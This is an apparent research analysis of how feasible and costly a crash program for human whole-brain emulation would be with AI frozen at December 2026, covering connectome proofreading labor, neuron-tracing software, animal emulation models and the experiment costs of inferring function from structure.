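Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap gave a range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second for emulating a brain, depending on how much biology the model includes. No data center could come near the top of that range. Simulations that follow every atom usually cover at most a few millionths of a second, even for small parts of a cell. If an emulation needed that much detail throughout the brain, a crash program would fail no matter how many chips it bought.

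If the emulation is anything like the moderately complex model, the computing needed to run it shouldn't delay the program. The full machine is needed only at the end, and smaller emulations should show how much detail is necessary long before then. The computers for tracing are needed sooner, because they have to keep up with the microscopes from the first months of the scan.

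## Who would correct the tracing of 86 billion neurons?

Computers would trace the neurons, and people would have to find and fix the mistakes. At the speed people have proofread human cortex so far, proofreading a whole brain would take about 150 million person-years. Google's PATHFINDER software might reduce this to between 2 million and 9 million person-years, which would still require roughly 200,000 to 900,000 people working for ten years. Protein barcodes are another way to save labor, but they probably won't work in a human donor.

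### Why rare mistakes matter

Segmentation often starts with a neural network that estimates how likely each pair of neighboring voxels is to lie inside the same cell. Other software groups the voxels into fragments and joins fragments that seem to belong together. Failing to join two pieces of one neuron is called a split error, and joining pieces of two different neurons is called a merge error.

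Merge errors usually do more damage than splits because they add connections that don't exist, whereas a split removes some real ones from the map. Merges also chain together, so if the software joins neuron A to B and B to C, it treats all three as one cell. Developers therefore often set the software to leave fragments separate when a join is doubtful, which gives people more splits to repair.

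Even very rare errors add up because axons are so long. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that an axon 1 mm long crosses 50,000 images if the images are 20 nanometers apart. If the software has a one-in-10,000 chance of losing the axon at each image, it will make an average of five mistakes per millimeter and have a 0.7% chance of making none. With a one-in-a-million chance, it will usually trace the millimeter correctly, but a 10-centimeter axon crosses 5 million images, so it will again make an average of five mistakes (own calculations).

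Tracing errors cluster where an axon is thin or the images are poor. Misaligned images are a major cause. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the best software leaves as few as 0.06% of neighboring image pairs misaligned, but that is still 30 pairs per millimeter (own calculation).

Each correction is quick, but a neuron needs many of them. FlyWire, the map of the fly brain, took about 3 million edits (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics*). That is about 22 edits per neuron, at about 79 seconds each (own calculation from the 33 person-years of proofreading). Mouse neurons need far more edits than fly neurons. About 1,500 proofread cells in the MICrONS volume took over a million edits (Park, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025, *Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale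 molecular context*), or about 670 per cell (own calculation).

### The labor for a human brain

Experts spent over 3.5 hours per neuron correcting H01, the cubic-millimeter sample of human cortex. The simplest estimate applies that to the whole brain (own calculation):

1. 86 billion neurons × 3.5 hours is about 300 billion hours.
2. At 2,000 hours per person-year, that is 150 million person-years.
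3. At $10 per hour, the rate Zanichelli and colleagues assume for outsourced proofreaders, it costs $3 trillion.

This treats all neurons alike, but they differ. About 69 billion, most of them small, are in the cerebellum, which coordinates movement and takes up only 10% of the brain's volume. Another 16 billion are in the cortex, and fewer than 1 billion are in the rest of the brain.

An estimate of 3.5 hours is probably much too low for the large cortical neurons. H01 is a slab only 0.17 mm thick, so long axons leave it, and proofreaders could correct only the part inside. A large mouse cortical neuron takes about 40 hours to proofread, and even that covers only the nearby branches of its axon.

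A better estimate might allow 40 hours for each of the 17 billion neurons outside the cerebellum and half an hour, about the time a fly neuron takes, for each one inside it. The total would be about 357 million person-years, or $7.1 trillion, with only 5% of it for the cerebellum (own calculation). Half an hour may be optimistic, since many cerebellar axons are very thin and run for millimeters, but allowing two hours per cerebellar neuron would raise the total by only about 15%.

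Wellcome's figure of 100,000 person-years for a mouse, multiplied by 2,400 for the larger volume of a human brain, gives a similar total of 240 million person-years (own calculation).

The hourly rate is also uncertain. The research proposal *Mapping the Molecular Brain* gives 30 hours and £1,000 per neuron, or £33 per hour, and the Wellcome budget implies $35 to $105 per hour (own calculations). A program that needed millions of workers would probably have to pay more than $10 per hour.

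### What PATHFINDER saves

Older tracing software mostly judges whether two fragments belong together from the place where they meet. PATHFINDER also uses the shape of the whole neuron. It divides the images into fragments, then finds many possible ways to join them. A separate network, which covers a larger region, scores how plausible each resulting shape is. An axon that suddenly turns back on itself or leads to a second cell body would presumably score badly, even if the join looked fine up close.

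The developers tested it on all the axons in a block of mouse cortex, where it made about a tenth as many errors as the best earlier method. They calculated that people could therefore proofread a whole mouse brain up to 84 times as fast as earlier estimates implied. That upper figure depends partly on how accurate the earlier estimates were.

The test images were also unusually good. An ion beam stripped away very thin layers of tissue, and a multibeam electron microscope imaged each new surface. The human scan might instead use thicker sections cut with a diamond knife, which make thin axons harder to follow. Zanichelli and colleagues report a fivefold saving for axons in a newer mouse data set made from ordinary sections, though with different software. With only a fivefold saving, a human program would still need 30 million to 71 million person-years (own calculation).

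A more recent result from Google suggests that the 84-fold figure may be too high, or that it starts from a higher baseline than Wellcome's. In *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping*, Januszewski and Rieger (2026) describe training a network on 1,795 real mouse axons to generate artificial ones. Experts couldn't tell these from real fragments. PATHFINDER made 4.4% fewer errors when artificial shapes made up 10% of its training data. They say this would save 157 person-years of proofreading on a mouse brain. If labor falls in proportion to errors, proofreading a mouse brain with PATHFINDER would take about 3,600 person-years without the artificial shapes (own calculation: 157 ÷ 0.044). That is only a 28-fold reduction from Wellcome's 100,000.

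The table applies these figures to a human brain (own calculations, at $10 per hour).

| Basis of the estimate | Without PATHFINDER | With PATHFINDER | Cost with PATHFINDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 hours for every neuron | 150 million person-years | 1.8 million | $36 billion |
| Wellcome's mouse figure, scaled by volume | 240 million | 2.9 million | $57 billion |
| 40 hours for large neurons, half an hour for cerebellar ones | 357 million | 4.3 million | $85 billion |
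| Google's 157 person-years, scaled by volume | Not stated | 8.6 million | $171 billion |

The first three rows use the full 84-fold gain. At $35 per hour, the last column would range from $125 billion to $600 billion.

A crash program could conceivably pay these amounts, but recruiting enough proofreaders would be harder. Finishing in ten years would take 180,000 to 860,000 of them working full-time, plus people to train them and check their work. The proofreaders wouldn't all need to be scientists, since volunteers contributed to FlyWire. To finish in the same time with a more manageable 10,000 proofreaders, the program would need software that cuts the labor by a further factor of 18 to 86 (own calculation).

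### Barcodes need a living brain

Park and colleagues tested E11 Bio's barcoding method, called PRISM, in the mouse hippocampus:

1. They injected a mixture of viruses carrying the genes for 18 protein tags. Each infected neuron received a random selection of the genes and filled itself with those tags.
2. At least three weeks later, they killed the mice, sliced the brains and swelled the slices fivefold.
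3. They stained and imaged the tags and five synaptic proteins over 12 rounds.
4. Software used the tags to help trace the neurons. It then compared the mix of tags in nearby fragments and joined those that matched.

With the barcodes, the software could trace neurons about eight times as far without an error as it could with a single green label. The reduction in proofreading was smaller. In the segmentation test, the barcodes cut the number of edits needed before the automatic matching step roughly in half, from 1,466 to 690. The team did not compare the method with PATHFINDER, which works on a different kind of image.

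Barcodes are especially useful where tissue is missing, because matching barcodes can identify the same axon on both sides of a gap. Park and colleagues simulated gaps and found that this could work across hundreds of micrometers, although neurons with similar barcodes are mistaken for each other more often as the gap gets larger.

The volume tested was about 0.01 mm³, and a human brain is 120 million times larger (own calculation). Only 49% of the 298 cell bodies in it had any tags. About 80% of the tagged cells had a unique combination, but that share would fall in a larger volume. Giving each of 86 billion neurons a unique combination would take at least 37 tags, even if every combination were equally common (own calculation: 2³⁷ is about 137 billion).

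Barcodes don't have to be unique, though, because software can also use a fragment's position. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that with 25 tags, about 10 million human neurons would share a synapse with a neuron that has the same barcode. That is about 0.01% of the brain's neurons, which might be an acceptable error rate.

The main obstacle in a human donor is delivering the barcodes. Only living neurons can make the tags, so someone would have to infect the donor's brain with the viruses weeks before death. Park and colleagues estimate that a typical injection labels about a million cells, so reaching every human neuron would take at least 86,000 injections, even if no two overlapped (own calculation). Injecting viruses into the bloodstream would avoid brain surgery, but the best such virus that Zanichelli and colleagues mention reaches only 5% to 20% of brain cells.

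A terminally ill volunteer might agree to the procedure, but filling most neurons with foreign proteins could provoke an immune reaction or change how the brain works. A crash program should not take that risk with a brain it wants to copy, so it should plan its human scan without virus-delivered barcodes.

Barcodes could still help indirectly. Barcoded mouse brains could provide reliable examples for training tracing software, and researchers might be able to barcode small pieces of human tissue kept alive in labs after surgery. If the program labels natural proteins to find out how neurons work, differences in those proteins could also help distinguish neurons, though much less effectively than barcodes, since neighboring neurons of the same type have similar proteins.

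### Can AI replace the proofreaders?

PATHFINDER reduces the number of mistakes that people have to correct. AI can also be trained to make the corrections. *Autoproof* (2025) did this for the male fly map, using proofreaders' past decisions as training data. It estimates that the system could provide 90% of the value of standard proofreading at 80% lower cost. The system also attached 200,000 loose fragments automatically, which saved about four person-years of work, or 2.4 minutes per fragment (own calculation).

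In *ConnectomeBench2*, Brown, Farkas and colleagues (2026) collected 716,485 expert decisions from mouse, human, zebrafish and fly maps. They trained one network on the microscope images and the 3D shapes of the fragments, and it matched human accuracy at correcting splits and recognizing merges.

General AI models do much worse. *ConnectomeBench* (2025), an earlier test that used pictures of the neurons' shapes, found that the models were surprisingly good at correcting splits but had trouble with merges. Li and colleagues instead gave models the microscope images from ConnectomeBench2, with the fragments tinted. The models had to determine whether a red and a blue fragment belonged to the same neuron in the split test, and whether a red fragment was really a single neuron in the merge test.

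They also trained smaller, openly available models on proofreaders' decisions and compared these models with specialist networks that only classify images. Each score below is the average of the accuracy on "yes" cases and the accuracy on "no" cases, so guessing gives 50%.

| Model and test | Splits | Merges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, shown four examples, mouse | 74.1% | 65.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, shown four examples, mouse | 76.4% | 68.0% |
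| Gemma 4 12B, trained on the full data set, four species | 95.0% | 90.9% |
| Best open model trained only on mouse and fly, human tissue | 83.1% | 77.3% |
| Best specialist network trained only on mouse and fly, human tissue | 85.4% | 66.9% |

Freezing general AI should have little direct effect on proofreading, because small specialist networks are about as accurate as the trained open models on familiar tissue and cost less to run. The general models available in December 2026 may do somewhat better than the two tested here, but the program doesn't depend on them.

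The drop in accuracy on human tissue matters more. The best open model in the split test scored 93.3% on mouse tissue but 83.1% on human tissue, which it had never seen in training. A crash program would need many examples from human tissue. The merge results are especially uncertain because the full test set contains only 60 human merge decisions.

Even software with 95% accuracy couldn't replace people entirely. If a large neuron needs 670 corrections and the software gets 5% of them wrong, about 33 mistakes remain (own calculation). The software could handle the clear cases and send the doubtful ones to people, but only if it can estimate its own chance of being wrong. Brown and colleagues found that their network's estimates were reliable on familiar kinds of tissue but less reliable on unfamiliar ones. They could predict where the estimates would be less reliable from how much the new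 data differed from the training data.

These savings can't all be multiplied together. Combining Autoproof's fivefold saving with PATHFINDER's 84-fold saving would give less than a 420-fold saving, because both remove many of the easy errors. The mistakes left after PATHFINDER are probably harder for other software too.

### Are the existing tools enough?

If PATHFINDER works as well on human brains as it did on the mouse test block, a crash program could correct the tracing with existing tools, but it would need an enormous workforce. The resulting map would be about as complete as today's proofread maps, which is good enough for a generic emulation. A personal emulation would need more correction.

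The program would have a much better chance if it could keep improving its tracing networks, which the baseline reading of frozen AI allows. Brown and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the amount of training data, so more examples should help. At FlyWire's speed, 1,000 proofreaders could make about 91 million corrections in a year, 127 times the number of decisions in ConnectomeBench2. At $10 per hour, they would cost only $20 million (own calculations). Training existing network designs on these corrections might provide a large part of the further 18- to 86-fold saving, though nobody knows how soon the improvement would level off.

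Under the stricter reading, the program couldn't retrain the networks for human tissue. If PATHFINDER then reduced proofreading work only tenfold, the remaining work would take 15 million to 36 million person-years and cost $300 billion to $710 billion at $10 per hour (own calculation). Finishing within ten years would take 1.5 million to 3.6 million people.

Better software could also shift the cost from people to computers. The 84-fold gain counts only human time, so the computing might still cost $19 billion to $1.9 trillion. A cheaper segmentation method would raise the total cost if it made many more mistakes. For example, if proofreading costs $100 billion, software that saves $10 billion of computing but makes 20% more errors would add about $20 billion of labor (own calculation).

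Early on, the program could test its most important assumption, which is how much proofreading time PATHFINDER saves. One multibeam microscope could image a cubic millimeter of human cortex with 10-nanometer voxels in about two months (own calculation: 10¹⁵ voxels at 200 million per second). Proofreaders could then time their work on it with and without PATHFINDER, before the program decided whether to hire 10,000 of them or a million.

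## How would the program learn what each neuron does?

A wiring map shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly they affect one another or how they change with experience. The experiments needed to learn how to infer these properties from the brain's structure could cost anywhere from about $100 million to more than $10 billion. The range is wide because no one knows how many experiments it would take.

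### What a map leaves out

In an integrate-and-fire model, the incoming current I is a sum over all the neurons that connect to a given neuron:

I = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Each s is 1 if that neuron has just fired and 0 if it hasn't. Each w is the strength of that neuron's connection, and is negative if the connection is inhibitory. A map shows which connections exist, but not their strengths, the neuron's firing threshold, or how fast its voltage leaks away. The last two depend on the ion channels in the neuron's membrane.

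The same chemical can excite one neuron and inhibit another, or act much faster on one than on the other, because the neurons have different receptors, the proteins that detect incoming chemical signals. Electron microscopes can't tell most receptors apart. A map also leaves out neuromodulators, chemicals that can spread beyond a single synapse and change how many neurons respond. Zanichelli and colleagues report that even the roundworm has over 300 neuropeptides, small protein fragments that act as signals, and that researchers have matched neuropeptides with receptors in 461 signaling pairs. A map is also a snapshot, so it can't show the rules of plasticity.

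Modelers can try to fill in the missing numbers by adjusting them until the model matches recordings, but many different sets of numbers can produce the same activity. Suppose neurons A and B always fire together and both excite neuron C. Connection strengths of 3 and 1 give C the same input as strengths of 1 and 3, so recordings of normal activity would fit both models equally well. If experimenters silence A, though, C should lose three quarters of its input under the first model and one quarter under the second. They can do this with optogenetics, in which they give neurons light-sensitive proteins and then use light to switch the neurons on or off.

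A map also narrows the choices, because if A doesn't touch C, the strength of the connection between them is probably zero. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) tested this idea on a simulated zebrafish, whose true mechanisms the researchers could look up. Accurate forecasts of familiar activity were a poor sign that a model had found the right mechanism. Models did much better when they started from the wiring, and they needed recordings made while something stimulated the fish's senses. The simulated fish has only one circuit, which links vision to movement, so a real brain will probably be harder.

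### The worm

With only 300 neurons, the roundworm should be the easiest animal to emulate, and researchers have had its wiring since 1986. OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, tried to simulate the animal from its ion channels up to its behavior. The team had electrical measurements for only a few of the worm's ion channels and used data from other species for the rest. Their simulated nervous system could drive a body but received no sensory signals from it.

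BAAIWorm (2024), the most advanced worm model, closes that loop. It has 136 detailed neurons, 14 types of ion channel and a body with 96 muscles, and it can crawl in a realistic zigzag toward an attractive chemical. Its builders checked five neurons against electrical recordings and chose settings for the others by grouping neurons with similar functions. They then adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms. A good match is therefore only weak evidence that the synapses are right, for the same reason that recordings can't distinguish A from B.

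In a 2023 experiment, Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head while recording others, and measured how signals travel between 23,433 pairs. That is about a quarter of all the pairs in the animal (own calculation: 300 × 299 = 89,700, counting each direction separately). The signals often didn't travel as expected from the wiring, because neurons also communicate through chemicals, such as neuropeptides, released outside synapses. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no worm simulation yet includes neuropeptides.

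Some modelers have trained ordinary artificial neural networks on recordings of worms' neural activity, without modeling the biology. In 2024, Quilee Simeon and colleagues pooled data from 284 worms and could predict activity for about 14 seconds (20 steps of 0.7 seconds each). They estimated that reaching about two minutes (180 steps) would take 30 times as much data, from around 8,400 worms. A program could afford that many worms, but a model that predicts only two minutes of activity would be a very limited emulation.

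The worm's record is discouraging, but it may make the problem look harder than it is in other animals. Many of the worm's neurons use gradually changing voltages instead of spikes, and the worm relies unusually heavily on signals outside synapses.

### The fly

The fruit fly provides the best evidence that wiring can predict behavior. For the 2024 Berkeley model, Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the FlyWire map into a network of about 140,000 integrate-and-fire neurons and 50 million synapses. They based each connection's strength on its number of synapses, and used software to predict each neuron's transmitter and so whether the neuron excites or inhibits others. They didn't tune individual neurons to match recordings.

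To test the model, they switched on particular sensory neurons and followed the activity through the brain. Sugar-sensing neurons activated the motor neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts, and touch-sensing neurons in the antennae activated neurons that trigger grooming. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that the model predicted motor behavior with 95% accuracy. But these behaviors are short and reflex-like, and their circuits may tolerate large errors in connection strengths because activity only has to reach the right output.

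Another 2024 model, by Janne Lappalainen and colleagues, covers 64 types of cell in the fly's visual system. They took the wiring from a map and trained only the unknown parameters on a visual task. The model's activity matched that of real neurons in dozens of experiments, even though they hadn't fitted it to those recordings. This may be a more useful precedent for a human program than Shiu's model, because knowing what a circuit is for could replace some of the missing measurements. The method would be harder to apply to parts of the human brain whose task nobody can define.

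Both models depend on how well the synapses in a map indicate a connection's strength. *Synaptic counts approximate synaptic contact area in Drosophila* supports counting synapses to estimate the total area of contact between two fly neurons, but it says that two connections with the same count can still differ in strength.

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems connected Shiu's model to a virtual body. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg (2026), claimed "91% behavior accuracy" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* from the wiring, synapse counts, signs and simple neurons alone. He concluded that the architecture of a brain captures more than the neuron model does. He doesn't explain in the announcement how the 91% was measured, and he concedes that the simulated fly can't form long-term memories.

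Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a more careful account. The system repeats this cycle every 15 milliseconds:

1. Events in the virtual world, such as touching sugar or collecting dust, activate sensory neurons in the brain model.
2. Activity spreads through the brain model.
3. Software reads a few hand-picked output neurons, including one for walking forward and two for steering, and turns their activity into commands.
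4. Controllers that engineers had already trained to imitate real flies carry out the commands, and the movement changes what the fly senses.

A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. Eon chose some of the links between neurons and movements by hand, and activity in the visual system had little effect on behavior. Eon wrote that the results don't prove that structure alone is enough to recover all of a fly's behavior.

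Critics focused on the controllers. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that the brain model doesn't coordinate the legs, which in a real fly is done by about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord. A short script that made the body groom when dusty, eat when near sugar and otherwise walk would produce a similar video. This objection seems right, since Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes another virtual fly that walks and flies realistically under the control of a network trained on fly movements, without a wiring map. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* quotes Kenneth Hayworth, one of Eon's advisers, who had told the company not to announce an upload without very good evidence.

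Shiu's original tests are stronger evidence than Eon's video because he compared the activity of simulated and real neurons, without a trained body that could hide the model's mistakes. Shiu now works at Eon and co-wrote the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, so praise for his model from Eon or in that report isn't independent.

Eon's approach could be a better test if it used the newer fly maps that include the nerve cord. Nexithon Technologies reports that within days of the male map's publication in September 2026, hobbyists had connected it to video games such as Minecraft. This shows that a fly-sized model has become easy to run, but not that it responds like a fly.

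### The zebrafish

A young zebrafish is transparent, so a microscope can record most of its brain while it behaves. For *ZAPBench*, Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues (2025) recorded 71,721 neurons in a six-day-old fish for about two hours. They held its head still in front of a virtual-reality display, left its tail free to move, and showed it nine visual conditions. In one condition, they changed how far each tail movement seemed to carry the fish, and the fish adjusted how strongly it swam.

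In their benchmark, a model forecasts the next 32 frames, or about 30 seconds, from the previous 4 or 256 frames. The score is the average absolute difference between predicted and actual activity across all neurons. They kept one of the nine conditions out of the training data to test how well models predict activity in a condition they haven't seen.

Most models beat simple baselines, such as repeating each neuron's recent average, but left plenty of room for improvement. The best one used the three-dimensional video of the brain directly. Models that used a separate activity trace for each neuron seemed to use little information from other neurons. This is a concern for emulation, because a model can forecast a neuron fairly well from its own past without representing how the brain is connected.

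Other teams have since trained models on zebrafish activity. *A Sensing Whole Brain Zebrafish Foundation Model for Neuron Dynamics and Behavior* (2025) predicts each neuron's chance of spiking in the next third of a second with an average error below 0.02. The low error may not mean much, because if most neurons are quiet most of the time, a model could achieve it by nearly always predicting silence. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) used AI to write models for ZAPBench, including one that adjusts each neuron's properties according to its recent activity. That model had to learn a rough substitute for the wiring from the recordings.

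After the recording, Lueckmann and colleagues imaged the same fish with an electron microscope, and Schons expected the map of its real wiring to be ready in 2026. The fish would be the first vertebrate with both a whole-brain activity recording and a whole-brain wiring map. Modelers could then test directly whether wiring improves their predictions.

The recording still has important gaps. The microscope took one frame every 0.914 seconds, and some zebrafish neurons fire about nine times per second, so one frame can blur eight spikes together (own calculation). It also measured calcium, which rises when a neuron is active, instead of voltage. The recording lasted two hours, which is long enough to see a fish adapt its swimming but too short to follow memories that form over days.

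### Why not record the human brain?

Schons estimates that a complete recording needs about 200 readings per neuron per second, which is 14 billion per second for a mouse brain and 17 trillion for a human brain. The largest mouse recordings cover a million neurons, each read about 20 times per second. Recording a whole mouse brain would therefore require a data rate 700 times higher, and recording a human brain would require a rate 860,000 times higher (own calculation).

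More money can't close that gap with today's methods. Electrode implants usually record up to 1,000 neurons each, so a human brain would need at least 86 million of them (own calculation). That many implants would destroy much of the tissue they were meant to record. Optical methods need no electrodes, but brain tissue scatters light, so microscopes can follow individual neurons only near an exposed surface. The neurons also have to make a fluorescent protein, which would mean genetically modifying cells throughout a living person's brain.

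Zanichelli and colleagues therefore recommend learning the relation between structure and function in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and then applying it to bigger brains. The program would also need to check that the relation holds in mammals. The MICrONS project recorded neural activity in a cubic millimeter of mouse cortex and mapped the wiring of the same tissue, so its data could provide an early test.

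Stanford's Digital Brain Project plans to train a model on brain data to predict activity rather than emulate a brain, so it doesn't need a synaptic map. The Transmitter reported in November 2026 that the project will collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, or about 140 hours each (own calculation). According to Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026), one type of scanner will locate activity to within about a millimeter and another will time it to the millisecond.

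The institute hopes that a model trained to match both kinds of data, along with people's behavior, will reveal activity in finer detail than either scanner can detect. That might work for groups of neurons, but as with the Fudan simulation, a model can match such coarse signals even if its wiring is wrong. Neuroscientists disagree about whether such models will even help explain how brains work, as The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports. For an emulation program, the Stanford data would be most useful for checking whether the finished model's overall activity looks human.

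### Estimating strength from size

*Structure and function of a neocortical synapse* (Holler, Köstinger and colleagues, 2021) makes the best case for inferring function from structure. The researchers kept slices of mouse cortex alive and attached electrodes to pairs of connected pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex. They made one neuron fire and measured the response in the other. Then they used light and electron microscopes to find and measure every likely synapse between the two.

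They found a linear relationship between a synapse's size and its strength. If this holds widely, the program could calculate each synapse's strength from its size in the scan, at almost no extra imaging cost. That would supply many of the missing w's in the equation above.

However, the result covers one kind of connection in one region of the mouse brain. The conversion from size to strength could differ for inhibitory synapses, other regions or humans. *Structure–function relation of the developing calyx of Held synapse in vivo* suggests that size and strength may not match at a very large synapse in the hearing pathway, at least during development.

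Researchers also can't tell from a synapse's size how it behaves from one spike to the next. Holler and colleagues calculated that a synapse has at least 2.7 sites on average where it can release packets of transmitter, while the standard view had been that it releases one packet at a time. Kevan Martin, one of the researchers, told the University of Zurich that synapses can therefore adjust their signals more dynamically than scientists had thought. Two synapses of the same size might respond differently to a rapid burst of spikes, for example if one weakens sooner.

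Measuring only the strongest connections may not be enough, even though a few are far stronger than the rest. *How synaptic strength, short-term plasticity, and input synchrony contribute to neuronal spike output* cites a study of ferrets in which a neuron's visual preferences depended on the combined effect of all its active synapses. Small errors in thousands of weak synapses could therefore add up. Synapses also change in size. *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons* reviews evidence that dendritic spines, the tiny bumps on which many synapses sit, grow, shrink, appear and disappear in living animals. A scan can capture a synapse's state at death, but not the rule that governs how it changes.

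### What the missing experiments would cost

The 2026 LessWrong post on emulation and AI is the only source here that estimates the cost of learning those rules. In its hypothetical standard measurement, technicians grow a human neuron of a known type from stem cells, stimulate it in a chosen chemical environment, wait for a set time, then preserve it and image its molecules. Each measurement would cost roughly $30 to $100 in supplies and microscope time.

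| Measurements | Microscopes | Automated cell-culture systems | Cost of a one-year campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | about $5 million |
| 1 million | 60 | 5 | about $100 million |
| 10 million | 600 | 50 | $0.5–1 billion |
| 100 million | 6,000 | 500 | $5–10 billion |
| 10 billion | 600,000 | 50,000 | $500 billion–1 trillion |

These figures are rough, and according to the post, the AI model Claude mostly wrote the appendix they come from. The post leaves open how many measurements are needed. A million might be enough if each type of neuron follows its own fixed rule, but it could take 100 million or more if the rules depend heavily on context.

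Either end of that range is easy to reach. Suppose the program studies 3,000 types of neuron, each with 10 patterns of input, 10 chemical states and 3 waiting times, and repeats every test 10 times. That requires 9 million measurements and costs a little under $1 billion. If the rule also depends on which type of neuron is sending the signal, and each type receives input from 30 others, the program needs 270 million measurements, which would cost $14 billion to $27 billion (own calculation, at $50 to $100 each). All of these inputs are assumptions. The program could save a lot by finding out early which of them matter.

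Time is harder to save, because lab-grown neurons take one to three months to mature. If stimulating, imaging and analyzing them takes another three months, the program would get through about two rounds a year, or ten in five years (own calculation). Each round could include thousands of experiments, but researchers would need the results before they could design the next round properly. Neurons in a dish are younger than those in an adult brain and receive different signals, so researchers would have to confirm the main findings in living animals and in human tissue removed during surgery.

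The alternative is to simulate the molecules. According to the post, one simulation of about 1,000 molecules in a single dendritic spine took about 2,400 processor-core hours to cover ten seconds. The post estimates that a simulation long and detailed enough to reveal a rule of plasticity would cost $20,000 to $2 million, so a million of them would cost $20 billion to $2 trillion. A simulation shows every step, not just the end, which might reduce the number needed by a factor of 10 to 100. Experiments on real neurons are still cheaper.

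### Why slow learning is the hardest part

Researchers can measure a neuron's response to a single input in a fraction of a second and repeat the test many times, but learning how a synapse changes over a week takes a week. They also need to measure the molecules inside the synapse at the beginning and end of that week, and the methods that show those molecules in detail destroy the tissue. So they have to preserve different neurons at different times and assume that they would all have developed the same way.

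Existing models of plasticity reproduce what happens when experimenters stimulate neurons in a few standard patterns. Nobody knows whether the models also work for the irregular activity of a normal day. Sleep, stress, hormones and drugs affect learning through chains of molecular reactions that these models leave out. For example, benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, make it harder to form memories.

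Errors in slow rules also accumulate. If a faulty rule strengthened a synapse by 1% too much each day, and nothing corrected it, the synapse would be 38 times too strong after a year (own calculation, 1.01 to the power of 365). Real brains have processes that keep synapses within limits, so the program would need to model those too. It would have to run the emulation for months of simulated time to find out whether the emulation stayed stable. Running it faster than real time could shorten the wait, but the animal used for comparison would still learn at its normal speed.

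### Simple neurons or molecular detail?

Researchers who favor simple neuron models can cite Shiu's fly model, which left out nearly everything about a neuron except its connections and still got several behaviors right. Schons thinks the main obstacle has been a lack of data to set the parameters, since even 1980s computers could run small models. According to the LessWrong post, people can lose large amounts of brain tissue and still think and speak, which suggests that thinking doesn't depend on getting every neuron exactly right.

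Davidad's plan for imaging membrane proteins is based on the opposite view, and the signals that Randi and colleagues found outside the worm's wiring support that view. Schons himself acknowledges that accurate models might need hundreds of molecular labels, which would multiply the cost of imaging a human brain.

Both sides could be partly right. Simple models have succeeded only with behavior that lasts seconds or minutes, and the strongest evidence that molecular detail matters concerns mood, internal state and learning. It seems quite plausible that simple neuron models would be enough for a human emulation to hold a short conversation, but that it would need much more molecular detail to learn a new job.

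A crash program could find out in the zebrafish or fly before it scans a human brain. The most informative experiment would go roughly like this:

1. Record, label and map several animals, and use them to learn rules that convert structure into neuron settings.
2. Map a new animal and build its model from those rules, without fitting anything to its recorded activity.
3. Build competing versions, one with wiring alone, one with synapse sizes as well and one with molecular labels too. Include a version with scrambled wiring as a control.
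4. Compare each version's predictions with how the animal behaved in situations that weren't in the training data, and with what happened when experimenters switched particular neurons on or off.
5. Repeat the test after the animal has learned something, starting the model from its state before the lesson.

Mapping kills the animal, so for the last step researchers would have to either estimate its earlier state from untrained animals or use a form of learning short enough to fit within one recording, such as the way zebrafish adjust their swimming.

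If the version with wiring and synapse sizes predicted responses to new situations and to switching off neurons about as well as a repeat recording of the same animal does, the simple view would hold for short-term behavior. The program could then scan the human brain without most of the molecular labels. If only the labeled version came close, the program would have to pay for the labels. Repeating the comparison after learning would show whether the slow rules need more detail than the fast ones. Carboncopies, a nonprofit that promotes brain emulation, has called for agreed success criteria since the Eon announcement, and the program should publish its own before anyone sees the results.

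The first combined zebrafish data set cost about $10 million. At that price, ten animals would cost about $100 million (own calculation), though later ones should be cheaper. A clear success would still need to be confirmed in mice. The worst result would be for every version to fail, because the program would then have to find out what was missing, and nobody can predict how long that would take.

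## How much longer does it take with AI frozen?

Suppose a crash program would take 20 years with the AI of December 2026 (a round number for illustration, not an estimate). If AI kept improving but stayed well short of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything), the program might finish five to ten years sooner. If superintelligence arrived five years into the program, it might finish 12 to 14 years sooner. The time saved depends mostly on how many experiments better AI would make unnecessary, and less on how fast AI works.

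### Digital work and physical work

AI can directly speed up work done on a computer. In an emulation program, that means writing software, aligning and tracing images, correcting the tracing, fitting models to recordings and designing experiments. The physical work includes raising animals, growing neurons, staining and cutting tissue, imaging it, and building the factories that make the microscopes.

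A simple formula shows what faster digital work is worth:

total time = physical time + digital time ÷ speed-up

The speed-up is relative to a team that already uses the models of December 2026, because a program with frozen AI has those too. Only time saved on work that holds up the rest of the program counts toward it. If proofreaders can correct last month's images while the microscopes take new ones, faster proofreading saves money but doesn't shorten the program.

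The table applies the formula to the 20-year program (own calculations).

| Digital share of the 20 years | Digital work twice as fast | Ten times as fast | 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19 years | 18.2 | 18.0 |
| 30% | 17 years | 14.6 | 14.1 |
| 50% | 15 years | 11 | 10.1 |
| 80% | 12 years | 5.6 | 4.2 |

Computer scientists call this pattern Amdahl's law. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* applies it to research in general: if many slow parts remain, making the others even a hundred times faster does little to speed up the whole project.

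A crash program probably belongs in the upper half of the table. It can hire more people for digital work that is easy to divide up, so its remaining delays come mostly from tissue, cells and machinery.

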